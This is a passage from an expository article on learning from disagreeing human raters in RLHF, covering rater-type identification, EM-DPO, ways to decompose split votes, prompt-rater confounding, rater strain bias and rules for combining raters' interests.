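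Economists studying the same model established the general result in 2012. If unlimited raters each choose once among three answers, the full distribution of feature weights is identifiable, provided that the features vary enough and rewards are weighted sums of them. Even with a third answer, the learner must still assume a model of how raters choose, in this case the soft-optimal rule.

Chidambaram and colleagues also developed an algorithm, EM-DPO, that sorts raters into types, much as the earlier method sorted buses, and trains a separate chatbot for each type. It can use several comparisons from the same rater. It assumes that prompts are unrelated to the rater's type, as they would be if the company assigned them at random.

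### What a split vote can mean

Raters may disagree because they have lasting differences in taste, because they choose on a whim, or because they have no preference but cannot skip the question. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out when a learner can distinguish these explanations without assuming the Bradley–Terry model.

For each comparison, they define three quantities:

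- μ is the overall lean, from −1 if everyone chooses B to 1 if everyone chooses A.
- τ is lasting disagreement, measured as the variance between raters in how they lean.
- α is the share of responses in which the rater has no strict preference.

They assume that a rater who has no preference but must choose tosses a fair coin. The share of raters who choose A is then (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous forced choices identify μ. They prove that the other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy

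α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If A gets 70 percent of the votes, for example, μ is 0.4. The share of responses that are coin tosses could then be anywhere from 0 to 60 percent, and more data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

| Possible explanation of a 50–50 split | Same rater agrees when asked again | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater chooses on a passing whim | 50% | 0% |
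| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same rater again identifies τ, and letting raters abstain identifies α. The learner needs both to distinguish all three explanations. The value of τ is twice the difference between how often two raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier choice. In the example with values of 1 and −10, two raters would disagree 50 percent of the time, but a rater would contradict themselves only 28 percent of the time. This gives a τ of about 0.45, so the near-even vote would no longer look like indifference.

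Each explanation calls for a different response. A company could average out whims, offer different answers to people with lasting differences, and ask for more information when nobody has a clear preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their rules for choosing between these responses only on artificial data that met their assumptions. Real raters may remember their first choice and repeat it, which would make a whim look like a lasting preference. Raters who settle ties by always picking the longer answer would also appear to have a lasting preference.

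### When raters write their own prompts

In many datasets, the people who compare the answers also wrote the prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the rater's aim is then a hidden confounder, because it affects both which answers they see and which they prefer. In one of their examples, medical experts ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and prefer them that way. A reward model trained on these comparisons may learn that specialised questions call for jargon, and then give a poor answer to a patient with a rare disease.

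Recording the raters' aims helps only if people with each aim have judged answers to every relevant kind of prompt. If only experts ask about rare diseases, the ratings don't show how anyone else would like those questions answered.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with the same helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from Anthropic. The prompts in the two halves differ, since many in the harmlessness half were written to provoke a harmful answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic ratings of the helpfulness half for harmlessness and of the harmlessness half for helpfulness, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the type of prompt matched the rater's aim, from half the time (no link) to always. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, and the models were given the rater's aim.

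The simplest model received the aim as an extra input. The adversarial model had a separate output for each aim, and its training discouraged text representations that revealed the aim. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the rater's choice on new comparisons.

| Prompts matching the rater's aim in training | Simple model, matching | Simple model, mismatched | Adversarial model, matching | Adversarial model, mismatched |
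|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As the link grew stronger, both models got better at the matching cases and worse at the mismatched ones. A company that tested its model only on comparisons collected in the same way as the training data would see an improvement. The adversarial model helped only when the training data contained some mismatched cases. Without any, neither model did much better than chance (50%) at predicting how raters with one aim would judge answers to the other kind of prompt.

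Real records are harder to use than this test suggests because they rarely include the rater's aim. Also, a model rather than people rated the mismatched cases, so the exact percentages may not hold for human raters.

Features that usually occur together cause a similar problem even without a hidden aim. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a reward that gave one quarter of the weight to an answer's truthfulness and three quarters to how well it followed instructions. They tested the model on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on these pairs fell from 64.5 percent when the two features were uncorrelated in training to 57.8 percent when their correlation was 0.9. On pairs like those in training, it fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent. Enough data would eventually separate these two features, but more data of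 the same kind won't help if an aim always comes with one kind of prompt.

The most direct solution is to assign prompts to raters at random, which would also meet the assumption that EM-DPO makes about prompts. But random assignment could make individual ratings less informed, because a rater judging someone else's medical question may not know what that person needed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking raters for their reasons and showing them pairs of answers that differ in only one respect.

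### Raters whose state changes during the work

The same rater may also judge differently after hours of reading distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strained raters may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They propose an audit to check chatbots for signs of this, but have no data from raters yet. Most of the evidence that such work causes strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers.

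Their calculation shows why a large number of raters would not solve the problem. Suppose 20 percent of comparisons come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to prefer the supportive answer. That answer's share of wins then rises by 3 points, for example from 50 to 53 percent, and its fitted reward rises by 0.12 relative to the other answer. If λ is 0.1, this more than triples the odds that the trained chatbot gives the supportive answer.

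Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would make the 53 percent estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 50. Shared working conditions reduce the precision. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group correlate at 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. Checking the reward model against other ratings by the same people would not reveal the bias, because those ratings share it.

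The audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and situations where a chatbot might either offer support or refuse to engage. Its measures include how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much validation it offers compared with practical advice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters would have made chatbots more validating on the distressing prompts but not on the neutral ones.

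They acknowledge that finding this pattern would not show that strained raters caused it, because a company may have deliberately trained its chatbot to respond this way. Their planned pilot is even further from testing the cause. It compares three training stages of one open model, and GPT-4o, not human raters, gave the preference ratings for the new comparisons in the second stage. The pilot could show whether the measurements work, and perhaps whether one chatbot passes its style on to another.

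A direct test would follow the same raters over time or randomly vary what they read before making comparisons. Saravanan and colleagues recommend repeating questions, and the timing of the repeats would matter. The effect of strain looks like a lasting preference if a rater answers both times during the same stressful afternoon, but like a whim if the repeat comes weeks later.

### Combining the interests of different raters

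A learner that could identify every type of rater would still need a rule for combining their interests. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that a single chatbot for everyone should maximise the average reward across types. It also shows that anonymous comparisons can't identify this average, although some information about the raters can improve the result. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret across types, where a type's regret is how far the chatbot falls short of the best one for that type.

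These rules can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose there is no penalty for departing from the original chatbot, and the learner knows that some raters value an answer at 1 and the rest at −10.

| Rule | How often to give the answer if 70% like it | How often if 99% like it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the Bradley–Terry score | Always | Always |
| Maximise the average value | Never | Always |
| Minimise the largest regret | 9% | 9% |

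If the chatbot gives the answer with probability q, the expected loss is 1 − q for the people who like it and 10q for the others. The larger loss is smallest at q = 1/11, where the two are equal. This result doesn't depend on the size of each group, so a very small minority can have as much influence as a large one. Preference data can show what each rule would do, but choosing between the rules is a moral or political decision.

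Strengths of preference are also hard to compare across people, because choices reveal each rater's values only relative to that rater's temperature, or how noisy their choices are. The raters at −10 may care ten times as much as the others, or they may care equally and choose ten times as consistently. In the second case, their value on the others' scale is −1, and the average value of the answer that 70 percent like is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 instead of −2.3. Both explanations predict the same choices, so the learner can't distinguish them even if it knows each rater's type and sees unlimited comparisons. Aouad and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

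A company can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different people different answers. A student who says that money is tight can get information about grants without anyone else having to read it. This doesn't work for a request that could harm someone else. In Anthropic's dataset, the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness came from two different instructions to raters, so finding the types of rater would only recover those instructions. The company would still have to decide how much weight to give each.
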